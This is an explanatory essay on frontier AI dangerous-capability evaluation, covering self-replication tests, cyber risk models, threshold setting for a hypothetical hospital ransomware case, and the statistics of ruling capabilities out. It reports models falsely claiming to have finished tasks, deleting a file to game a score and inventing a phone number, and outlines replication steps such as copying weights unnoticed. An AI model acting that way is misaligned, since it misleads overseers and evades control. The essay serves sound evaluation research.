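That measure matters a great deal when a scenario requires several steps in a row. If attempts are independent, a model reaches 50% on pass@10 with a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. An agent that needed to complete four steps at that level would succeed at all of them about once in 50,000 runs with one try at each step, and once in 16 with ten tries at each. Which figure applies depends on the scenario. An agent could probably try ten times to open a cloud account, but it might get only one chance to copy weights out of a guarded data centre, because the first failure could alert the guards.

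Every model failed an identity check like those banks run on new customers, which required a convincing photograph of a forged document. This leaves other routes to money open, since the same models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money and handled cryptocurrency well. The institute concluded only that models would find it hard to use the traditional financial system without human helpers, and it expected newer models to do better on the check as they improved at generating images.

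The institute says that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but that success on all of them would not show that it can. An agent that starts each test from a clean, prepared state never has to build on its own half-finished work or stay unnoticed for weeks. In a biology example from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, agents learned to find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

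Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, and some recognised the environment as simulated and then refused to continue. These runs count as failures in the score but are no evidence that the model lacks the ability, so an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability has to read the transcripts of failed runs.

The institute later tracked results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. As in the first round, models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at getting copies running and keeping them running. The overall rate of 60% is therefore a poor measure of whether a model could complete the full sequence, because that depends on the later steps, where models are weakest. The institute judged real-world success unlikely at that point, but much stronger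 models have come out since, so this finding may not hold for current models.

### From test scores to step probabilities

Neither of these projects turns a test score into the chance that a step succeeds. SaferAI's nine cyber models attempt it. They range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a leading state conducting espionage, and each estimates harm as a product:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

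Murray and colleagues base the chance of success on steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour under 14 broad aims, such as "initial access" and "lateral movement". They decided against drawing a detailed tree for one typical network because a single network can't represent a whole class of targets, data at that level are sparse, and experts would have to supply too many numbers.

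Their published example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They assume ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that each gang member would earn about $210,000 in ransom before costs, which they found plausible given what is known about real criminals.

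The success rate of each step shows where AI could matter. Murray and colleagues estimate a 90% chance of collecting the victim's data, a 90% chance of keeping contact with the malware, and an 80% chance of encrypting the data so that backups don't save the victim. All three succeed together 65% of the time. Since the overall chance of success is 6.4%, the remaining steps together must succeed only about 10% of the time. An AI that made these three steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 9.9%. Most of the room for improvement is in the other steps, such as getting in, running code, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines.

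To connect this with tests, they used Cybench, the set of hacking tasks mentioned earlier, and BountyBench, which is built from real flaws that companies had paid people rewards for finding. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each set. For each step, experts then estimated how likely attackers would be to succeed with an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For the ransomware model alone, each expert made 50 such estimates, giving a range and a reason for each. Nine cybersecurity experts did this in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

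In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and colleagues tried the approach on a single step, the creation and use of malware. They split the step's probability into the chance that the attacker gets access to the capability and the chance of success given access. They assumed full access, reasoning that determined users can still get around most safeguards. For the hospital's limited release, an evaluator would want to estimate the chance of access instead.

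Nine experts could not do this for all nine risk models, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' estimates of step probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

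With the best test scores available in October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine models. It was below the baseline in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which lowers the average even if nobody believes the risk has fallen. I would not read much into those two results, and Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

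The list linking tests to steps is more useful for someone designing evaluations, because it shows where new tests are needed. Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark suits lateral movement very well. For ransom negotiation, they used Cybench because it has cryptography tasks and good encryption may strengthen the attacker's bargaining position, but this is a very indirect measure of negotiation. They found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, although deception is central to several of the nine scenarios.

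### When the list of steps is wrong

If a model does very well on the chosen step but people who use it get no closer to the outcome, the evaluator may have picked the wrong bottleneck. In a biological scenario, for example, the user may still lack the laboratory skill. Before building a large test, the evaluator can check for this with fairly little effort by giving some participants the finished product of the supposed bottleneck, such as working malware or a map of the network. If they still fail, something else was stopping them. A multi-step network simulation can reveal the same problem, since the evaluator can see where the attempts end.

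A correct choice of what to test can also go out of date. Once the hospital group reaches the record system half the time, the backups are just as much of an obstacle. Getting better at reaching the record system can then at most double the group's overall chance of success, so the evaluator should test the backups as well.

Routes that AI itself opens are harder to find, because the methods above start from history. Rodriguez and colleagues chose attack types partly by how often they occur. Murray and colleagues also favoured common attacks and removed combinations they thought unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. These choices make sense for modelling today's crime, but they exclude some of the cases where AI might change which attackers can carry out which attacks.

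They did try to detect part of this by modelling the same kind of attacker against small and large targets. For ransomware, they found no clear sign that AI would lead gangs to move up to large companies. For infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones. An attack that nobody attempts today, such as Murray and colleagues' example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, has a baseline of zero. A multiplier is useless there, so somebody has to guess the number of future attackers outright. They say that attacks nobody has thought of need a different approach.

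If someone reaches the outcome without completing a step listed as necessary, the list is missing a route. Evaluators can check for this by recording the steps used in each successful run. They can do the same with reports of incidents such as the one at Hugging Face.

The last weakness is that evaluators usually test one model at a time, while an attacker can use several. Two models can together satisfy a requirement set even if neither satisfies any set alone. Suppose one model gives the group a 50% chance of completing one step and a 5% chance of completing the next, while another model gives it 5% and 50%. With either model alone, the group has a 2.5% chance of completing both steps. If it uses the better model for each step, it has a 25% chance.

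Murray and colleagues briefly note that their method could represent several models with different abilities. Their "state of the art" setting in effect already combines two, since it takes its Cybench score from an Anthropic model and its BountyBench score from an OpenAI one. An evaluator can do the same deliberately by scoring all available models on each step and using the best score for each. If the product of these best scores is much higher than any single model achieves, testing the new model alone has understated the risk. The release committee should also compare the new model with this combination rather than with its strongest single rival. A model that is mediocre at most steps can still add more risk than a better one if it is the first to succeed at a step where all the others fail.

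## Defining the evaluation target and setting its threshold

The committee in the hospital scenario could not use "can write malware" as an evaluation target because it doesn't specify what the malware must do. Almost any coding model passes if a few lines that delete every file in a folder count, but the same model may fail if the malware has to get past a working hospital's defences. The target also leaves out the step the group struggles with. The group buys its malware, but it gets from the first computer it controls to the record system only one time in twenty.

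A usable target specifies what the evaluator measures, on which tasks, how performance is scored, what the score is compared with, and which claim a result would support. The entries below are also invented.

| Part of the target | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Getting from one office computer to the record system unnoticed |
| Model | A copy that does not refuse |
| Operators | People with general security knowledge and good command of AI tools, but no hospital experience |
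| Tasks | 60 practice networks, each modelled on a different mid-sized hospital, with standard security software running |
| Limits | One attempt and four working days per network; bought tools allowed |
| Success | The operator opens a dummy patient record before the software raises an alert in its two most serious grades |
| Score | Share of the 60 networks in which the operator succeeds |
| Baseline | Similar operators with the same tools, a search engine and older open-weight models, on similar networks |
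| Threshold | 10% |
| Claim if the rate is above it | With this model, such a group would reach the records in more than one in ten such hospitals |
| Claim if the rate is below it | It would reach them in fewer than one in ten, provided that the networks resemble real ones and the group gets no more out of the model than the operators did |

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends starting from the claim and asking whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. The success rate on these networks is a criterion, something an evaluator can observe. "Skill at attacking hospitals" is a construct, an abstract quality that an evaluator can only infer. Claims tend to shift from the criterion in the results to the construct in the press release.

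The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should write down what the target excludes and measure its components separately. This target doesn't include breaking in or defeating the backups. It combines two skills, moving through a network and avoiding detection, so the evaluator should record which one failed in each unsuccessful attempt.

### Construct validity and external validity

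A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. The NIST blog post *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives an example of poor construct validity in which people claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test measured how often it got maths problems right. A test has external validity if its results also hold outside the test.

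Gekker and colleagues describe two cases in which a model scored well without showing the skill being tested. In one, the model had to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. It wrote a command and the correct output without opening the file, because it had seen the challenge in training. In the other, an AI system had to produce output identical to a given file. It deleted the file, produced nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

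Fixing construct validity can reduce external validity. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can discover unknown flaws in software. The model may instead remember a flaw from its training data or, if it has internet access, look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. The best solution is probably to plant new flaws in freshly written code and leave the connection on, though this takes more work than reusing problems from an old competition.

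NIST's main guidance on such choices is AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests. NIST announced the first public draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. The draft starts with the objective, then turns to choosing benchmarks. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats external validity as one principle of test design, alongside comparability and cost control. External validity and comparability can conflict because fixed instructions make models easier to compare, but an attacker would adapt the instructions to each model.

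The international network's July 2026 guidance, which builds partly on that draft, asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the target directly, is related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest. The practice networks measure the hospital target fairly directly, so the main worry is whether they cover enough kinds of hospital. A written quiz on network security is only related to the target, so the evaluator would need evidence, for instance from security experts, that people who do badly on the quiz also fail in networks. To show that a benchmark predicts an outcome, the evaluator needs past cases in which both the score and the outcome are known. There are hardly any such cases for severe harm, and Keller and colleagues list the predictive value of pre-release tests among the field's open questions.

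External validity can fail because the practice networks are either harder or easier to break into than real hospital networks. A real hospital may have old, forgotten machines that make an intruder's work easier, or an alert employee who notices something odd. One possible check is to compare how often professionals succeed in the practice networks with the success rates reported by security firms that hospitals have hired to break into their real ones. If professionals succeed far more often in the practice networks, those networks are too easy.

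### Pass or fail, and partial credit

Scoring by the share of sub-tasks solved suits a scenario in which people get help with the hard parts of an attack. Here the operator is already part of the test, so the score can be pass or fail. The evaluator should still record how far each attempt got. Two models might both score 0 out of 60, even if operators using one never got past the first machine and operators using the other reached the record server 20 times but set off an alert there. Neither model currently reaches the threshold, but the committee should retest the second much sooner.

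An average of partial scores would make a bad threshold. If an attempt has four checkpoints and the first three are easy, a model can score 75% without any operator seeing a record. Checkpoints are better for judging how close a model is to the threshold than for deciding whether it has crossed it.

The rule for combining repeated attempts also depends on the scenario. The network suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. If a serious alert would get the hospital group locked out, the evaluator should count one attempt per target network. If the group could come back unnoticed, the evaluator should count a target network as lost when any of several attempts succeeds.

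### Reading a capability level from a curve

A single success rate depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. The evaluator groups the tasks by difficulty, calculates the success rate for each group, and plots the rates against difficulty. The curve usually falls from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the evaluator chose in advance, such as 10%.

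Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 2.0 Flash shows how much a model's level can depend on the cut-off and on a single result. The model's success rate was 50% on easy challenges, 14% on medium ones and 8% on hard ones, so its level is "easy" with a cut-off of 50% and between medium and hard with a cut-off of 10%. The 8% comes from one success in twelve, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. One more success would have raised it to 17%, and with a cut-off of 10% the model's level would then have been above the hardest difficulty tested.

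The evaluator needs most tasks to be near the point where the curve crosses the cut-off, and may need a pilot run to find that point. The cut-off should reflect how many chances the attacker gets.

The difficulty ratings on the horizontal axis are less reliable than they look. In AI 800-3, summarised in *New Report* (2026), NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Cybench rates its hacking tasks by how long the first human team took to solve them, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some cryptography challenges take long only because a computer has to try a huge number of keys.

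Ranking the tasks by how often models solve them would give a smoother curve, but the level could then no longer be stated in human terms, such as "what a professional can do in a day", which is how threat models usually describe attackers.

### Setting the threshold

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to have three properties:

- It is reasonably convenient to measure.
- It corresponds closely to the threat, so that someone can justify why a model at this level makes the harm more likely.
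- It is easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results will agree on whether the model has reached it.

The hospital threshold would fail the last of these if it defined success as "without being noticed", because experts could argue at length about whether a minor log entry counts. Defining success by the grade of the alert avoids that dispute.

Evaluators can set the threshold relative to expert performance, for example the rate at which professional intruders succeed in the same networks. Such a threshold is easy to understand if it specifies which experts and how much time they had. But it is only loosely related to harm, because a model well below expert level may help a novice a great deal, and one at expert level adds little at a step that attackers can already manage.

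The committee could also set a limit on uplift, for example by accepting an increase of up to five percentage points over the baseline in the group's success rate. This isolates what the model adds, but the baseline changes as other models come out. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by four points, every one of them passes, yet the rate goes from 5% to 25%. A committee that uses an uplift threshold therefore also needs either a ceiling on the success rate or a baseline fixed at a set date.

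The committee can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. In the earlier example, the group enters the network 90% of the time and, once it has reached the records, keeps them unavailable 50% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole route without the model is 2.25%. Suppose the committee will accept at most twice that. The highest acceptable success rate p at the middle step follows from

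0.9 × p × 0.5 = 0.045, so p = 0.10

The 10% in the target comes from this calculation, so any error in the other estimates carries over to it. For example, if hospitals' backups were worse and the last step succeeded 80% of the time, the middle step could succeed at most 6.25% of the time under the same 4.5% limit.

Gekker and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, because experts can agree more easily on whether an operator opened a record than on the probability of an attack. The committee can still use a risk estimate at the design stage to choose the threshold, which it then writes as a success rate.

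### The case for a safety margin

Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and the model may become more capable after the test through further training or better tools. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise also testing at levels somewhat below the threshold. The committee might increase its precautions at a warning level of 5%, before the model reaches 10%.

A margin between the warning level and the dangerous level works only if models pass through it slowly enough for someone to notice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways it can fail. Progress from one test to the next may exceed the margin. Or the capability meant to give the warning may appear at the same time as the dangerous one, because the same improvement in training produced both. Results from earlier models offer some guidance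 but can't rule out a sudden jump in capability. More frequent tests help with the first failure but do little about the second.

### Why ruling out takes more than ruling in

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with safety research, which has to show that nobody can make a system do certain things. It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a claim earns support by surviving severe tests, meaning tests it would probably have failed if it were false.

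Ten failed attempts are not a severe test of a 10% threshold. If the true success rate were exactly 10%, ten attempts would all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The evaluator can instead look for the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. With no successes in n independent attempts, the 95% upper bound is the rate u at which a clean sheet would occur 5% of the time:

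(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%, so a model well above the threshold could easily have produced this result. To rule out a success rate of 10% or higher at the same confidence level, the evaluator needs 29 failures in a row.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
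|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The table also shows how much work the safety margin adds. Excluding a level of 5% instead of 10% doubles the number of attempts to 59, which take 236 operator-days at four working days each.

Showing that a model has a capability takes much less evidence than ruling it out. Four successes in ten attempts are enough to conclude that the model's success rate is above 10%, because a model with a rate of 10% or lower would do that well only about 1% of the time. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can do the task at all.

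A rule that allows no successes also rejects some harmless models. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have at least one success in 29 attempts about a quarter of the time. The evaluator can instead plan to run 46 attempts and allow one success, which still excludes a true success rate of 10%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches the same problem by asking how far a clean sheet should change someone's mind. Let q₁ be the chance of success per attempt if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. After n failures, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

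Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If a dangerous model succeeds on 10% of attempts and an acceptable one on 5%, then 29 failures in a row reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 4.8. Someone who started out thinking the model was equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable would still put the probability that it is dangerous at about 17%. But if a dangerous model would succeed half the time and an acceptable one still 5%, four failures in a row reduce the odds by a factor of 13. A few attempts at a test on which dangerous and acceptable models have very different success rates are therefore more informative than many attempts at a test on which their rates are similar.

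Kaur uses the formula to defend benchmarks for common harms and to reject them for very rare ones. In her main example, an acceptable model produces harmful output half as often as a dangerous one. If the dangerous model's rate is 1%, 138 clean responses halve the odds that the tested model is dangerous, and 458 cut them to a tenth. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for both. If the rate is 0.1%, 520 clean responses lower the odds by only 23%. Below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean responses cannot halve the odds. Kaur argues that developers should then stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular weapons-related category is that rare.

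### Many tasks, not many tries

All of this arithmetic assumes independent attempts. Suppose that, with the model's help, the operators can always beat 10% of hospital networks and never beat the rest. If they attack one practice network 29 times, there is a 90% chance that every attempt fails, because that is the chance that the evaluator picked a network they can't beat. If they attack 29 different networks once each, the chance that every attempt fails is under 5%.

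NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The committee cares about hospitals in general, so it needs generalized accuracy. With m tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task shrink the second term and leave the first as it was.

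The benefit of adding questions rather than repeating them differs between tests. In NIST's analysis, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about logical validity. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions, so an evaluator would gain more there from adding questions than from repeating them.

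Survey statisticians use a rough correction for grouped attempts, dividing the total number by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Five attempts at each of six networks make 30 in total. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about ten independent attempts, and if none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 26% instead of 9.5%. The evaluator can't estimate ρ when every attempt fails and has to take it from easier tasks. Attempts by the same person can also be correlated, so if one operator attacks all 60 networks, the result may largely reflect that operator.

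A system's accuracy on single attempts doesn't determine how often it succeeds when it can try repeatedly. The Princeton comment notes that two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. Suppose both succeed 70% of the time. An attacker with three tries at each task would still succeed on only 70% of tasks with the first system, but on about 97% with the second if its failures are independent.

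### The objection that evaluators must outdo every attacker

The upper bounds above describe how often these operators succeed with these methods. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that no number of failed attempts gives an upper bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a better way to use it. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain type of software flaw. Researchers on another project gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. More attempts with the original tools would have measured the success rate with those tools more precisely, but would not have shown how much better tools could raise it.

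Barnett and Thiergart concede that misuse is easier to assess than harm from an AI system acting on its own, because evaluators need to find only what human attackers could get out of the model. Evaluators would still have to find every route that attackers could find, and be better than them at exploiting it. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible in principle, because evaluators can work with a copy that has no safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task, while attackers have only a monitored account. Evaluators could probably outdo amateurs this way, but perhaps not a state, whose abilities are secret. They lose this advantage once the weights are public or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes or capabilities.

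Google DeepMind sets a lower standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its evaluators aim to put in roughly as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. The paper describes exceeding that as "likely too conservative" but doesn't specify how much effort is enough. Matching a single attacker seems too little if many groups will have access, since the most successful of them determines the harm. This standard is easier to defend when the release is limited to a few hundred approved customers and the evaluators have one kind of attacker in mind.

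Kaur's calculation answers part of the objection by showing that failure to find a capability can be strong evidence that the model lacks it, when the test would have brought it out. But the evaluator has to know q₁, the chance that the test succeeds on a dangerous model, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators usually don't. If the testers' methods are poor, q₁ may be hardly higher than q₀, and finding nothing is then almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability. One way to estimate q₁ is to run the same test on a model known to have the capability and see how often the testers find it.

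Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers state what they are relying on. To conclude from a failed test that an existing model is safe, a developer has to assume that:

- the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm
- a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one
- the evaluators have brought out the model's capabilities adequately

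Success at the proxy must be necessary for the harm if the test is meant to rule the harm out, and should be close to sufficient if the test is meant to rule it in. Success on a written quiz about network security may be neither, since a model that fails the quiz can still give advice that an operator can follow, and a model that passes can be unable to apply the answers.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, but they currently see no way to justify them for systems acting autonomously. They list seven more assumptions for anyone who uses today's tests to predict what future models can do, including that warning signs appear before the dangerous capability and early enough to act on. Under their proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and reasons, as far as this is safe, and outside experts would review them. Regulators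 could halt development if a model was too dangerous or the developer's reasons were inadequate.

Halting development is more contestable than publishing the assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions about future models, so a strict regulator would have to stop work on more capable models regardless of the test results. Some people would welcome that, but those who wouldn't can still see the value of publishing the assumptions.

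These objections rule out a claim that nobody can misuse a model, but the hospital claim can withstand them because it covers only five people with a million dollars, one month and a monitored account. The evaluators can plausibly do better than such a group, though they would still have to defend the three assumptions in writing. If the committee published the weights, the same clean test result would support a much weaker claim.

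### Writing down the results and actions in advance

The international network recommends preregistration, which means documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the evaluator starts working with the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report which results would rule a capability in or out, what would have falsified their conclusions, whether they registered this beforehand, and how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

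In the hospital test, with 60 different networks, no successes put the upper bound on the success rate just under 5%, and one success puts it under 8%. With two successes, the evaluator can no longer rule out a rate of 10%, and only with 11 can the evaluator conclude that the rate is above 10%. Results from 2 to 10 successes are inconclusive, so the committee has to decide beforehand whether to count them against the developer, and here it has decided to do so.

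Before the test is run, the committee can calculate how such a rule would treat models with different true success rates. A model with a true rate of 10% would have at most one success, and so qualify for release, about 1% of the time. One with a true rate of 1% would qualify 88% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 5%, half the threshold, would qualify only 19% of the time and would end up in the undecided range about 81% of the time. If the committee finds that too strict, it should pay for more networks or change the rule before it sees any results.

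| Result in 60 networks | What it supports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | Success rate below 5% | Offer the model to approved customers; retest after twelve months or a major change |
| 1 success | Below 10%, but possibly above the warning level | Offer it to approved customers with closer monitoring; retest after three months |
| 2 to 10 successes | Neither above nor below 10% | Keep the model for the company's own staff until a larger test settles the matter |
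| 11 or more successes | Above 10% | Keep it for the company's own staff and strengthen the protection of the weights |
| 11 or more, and also 11 or more for the baseline operators | The group could already reach the records; the threshold does not show what the model adds | Hold the release, set an uplift threshold, then run a new comparison |
| More than five runs spoiled by faults in the networks or by a model finding the answers | No conclusion | Repair the test and repeat it on fresh networks; release nothing on this result |

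## Choosing the kind of test and the conditions it runs under

The hospital test needs 60 practice networks and 240 working days of operators' time, and a baseline group would need another 240 days. A committee that has to decide on several models a year will want to know when a test that needs fewer resources would be enough. The committee also has to set the test conditions, because the same model can score zero under some conditions and beat human experts under others.

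### Three types of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum sorts its members' tests by the argument for safety that a good result would support.

A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one that a developer has already evaluated. It can support release if the new model scores lower than a model that was safe enough without safeguards. It can also support release if the new model scores about the same as a model that particular safeguards made safe enough, and the developer will use those safeguards again. Suppose the committee approved last year's model for selected customers, with monitoring. If the new model does no better on any hacking test, the committee can approve it on the same terms without sending operators into practice networks. Most of the work is running automated benchmarks, which the Forum says takes days.

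When a new model is judged by comparison with an old one, any mistake in the judgement of the old one carries over. The comparison also covers only the abilities that the benchmarks measure. A model that has just learned to operate a computer through its screen may open new routes to harm even if it scores lower on written questions, so the Forum has specialists look at such abilities separately. The Forum also puts less trust in benchmark comparisons when a model is near a threshold, where a small gain in score could mean real progress towards the dangerous capability.

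A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can get an actor past a particular obstacle. In the hospital test, the obstacle is getting from an office computer to the record system. If the model can't help enough, the committee can release it, provided that the experts chose the right obstacle. For models near a threshold, the Forum gives a testing period of a few days to a couple of weeks, starting when the testers receive the model. Twenty operators with three networks each could finish the hospital test in 12 working days, but only if the evaluator had recruited them and built the networks beforehand.

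Some developers consider an obstacle to be still in place if performance is below expert level. The Forum acknowledges that this approach assumes people well short of expert level pose no unacceptable risk.

In a threat simulation assessment, people or an AI system attempt a large part of the scenario. For the hospital, they would start outside the network and try to make the dummy records unavailable for 24 hours. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that any single step is the bottleneck. Evaluators should still interpret failure cautiously, because the same teams might have succeeded in a slightly different network, or a few teams might have succeeded in a larger trial. Simulations can also make an attack look too easy, because the evaluator gives participants a clear goal and, in biology, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

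The Forum considers simulations the most direct measure of risk that is widely available. Simulations also make cheaper tests, such as bottleneck tests, more useful, because an evaluator who runs both on the same model learns what bottleneck test score goes with success in the simulation.

### Test formats and their costs

Each type of assessment can use several formats of test. The table runs roughly from cheap to costly.

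| Format | What a high result supports | What a low result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model knows the answers or can work them out | It lacks the knowledge, if it tried to answer |
| Automated agent tasks | It can complete such tasks alone in a prepared environment | It can't complete them alone with these tools and this budget |
| Expert red teaming | A skilled person can get dangerous help from it | This person found no such help in the time available |
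| Multi-step simulated environments | It can link the steps of a long attack on a network like this one | It gets stuck at a stage that the record identifies |
| Controlled trials with people | People like these do better with it than without it | Any improvement is probably smaller than the trial could detect |
| Open-world evaluations | It can do this real task at least once | Very little, unless the testers know what stopped it |

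Question sets are quick to run but can take a lot of work to write. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes a new set about things that go wrong in laboratory work. Biologists with doctorates submitted more than 100 procedures they had used themselves. The researchers kept 52, with three questions on each, and had 12 other experts answer one question per procedure as a baseline. Once such a set exists, a machine can score the answers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the UK AI Security Institute's first year of testing, says automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from such tests alone.

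In an agent task, software called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line, and lets it work step by step towards a goal that a program can check. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that scores on such tasks can overstate or understate a model's ability. Any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train a model on, so scores may rise without any wider gain in ability. But a capable agent may also fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human, which is unrelated to the ability the evaluator wanted to measure.

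Expert red teaming takes more human time. AISI has used two versions. In one, specialists ask for help with defined steps of a scenario, and in the other they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets them. The institute usually tests each scenario only once. It allowed several weeks for its most thorough level of testing, which includes full red teaming and sometimes a trial with people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at MIT, argues that red teaming tends to stop as soon as dangerous text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could have used the text or found it with a search engine.

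Simulated environments test whether the steps work in sequence. Wallace and colleagues used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and every model they tried scored zero unless it received hints. They take poor performance in such networks as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to attack alone. The result is weaker evidence about attacks by people using a model, because a skilled person can supply the hints.

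A controlled trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model. Large trials can take months to plan, run and analyse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the people in the trial may only be passing on its output, and the evaluator could use a cheaper agent test for later models.

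Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world evaluation" to mean a test that gives an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually with real services and real users. Humans may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs. In their example, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help five times, but only once because of its own failure, when it could not find login details it already had. The evaluators also found from the logs that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review form.

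The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied. Preparation took eight hours of staff time and another $50. Other open-world evaluations in the paper's survey cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, so the format can be much cheaper than a trial with people.

One success shows that an agent can do something, but gives almost no evidence of how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against ranking models by single runs, since two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do. For the hospital scenario, the format suits only lawful parts of the preparation, such as renting and setting up servers. Even for those parts, the evaluator has to watch the agent as it works, because tests that reach the live internet can harm outsiders.

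### Matching the conditions to the actor

A test should give the model the support it would have in the scenario. For the hospital group, the test conditions depend heavily on the type of release.

| Condition | Approved customers only; the group has a stolen account | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Measure ability on a copy that does not refuse, and test separately how hard it is to get past the refusals | Train the refusals away |
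| Further training | None, unless the developer offers it to customers | As much as the best-funded relevant attacker could manage |
| Tools | What the account offers, plus software the group can buy | Also tools that skilled outsiders might build and share |
| Internet access | On, with pages that contain the test's answers blocked | The same |
| Computing budget | What the account could use before the developer notices | What an attacker could rent |
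| Attempts | One per hospital if failure gives the group away, many for steps it can rehearse | The same |
| Human help | Operators with the group's skills | Also experts who adapt the model for other people |

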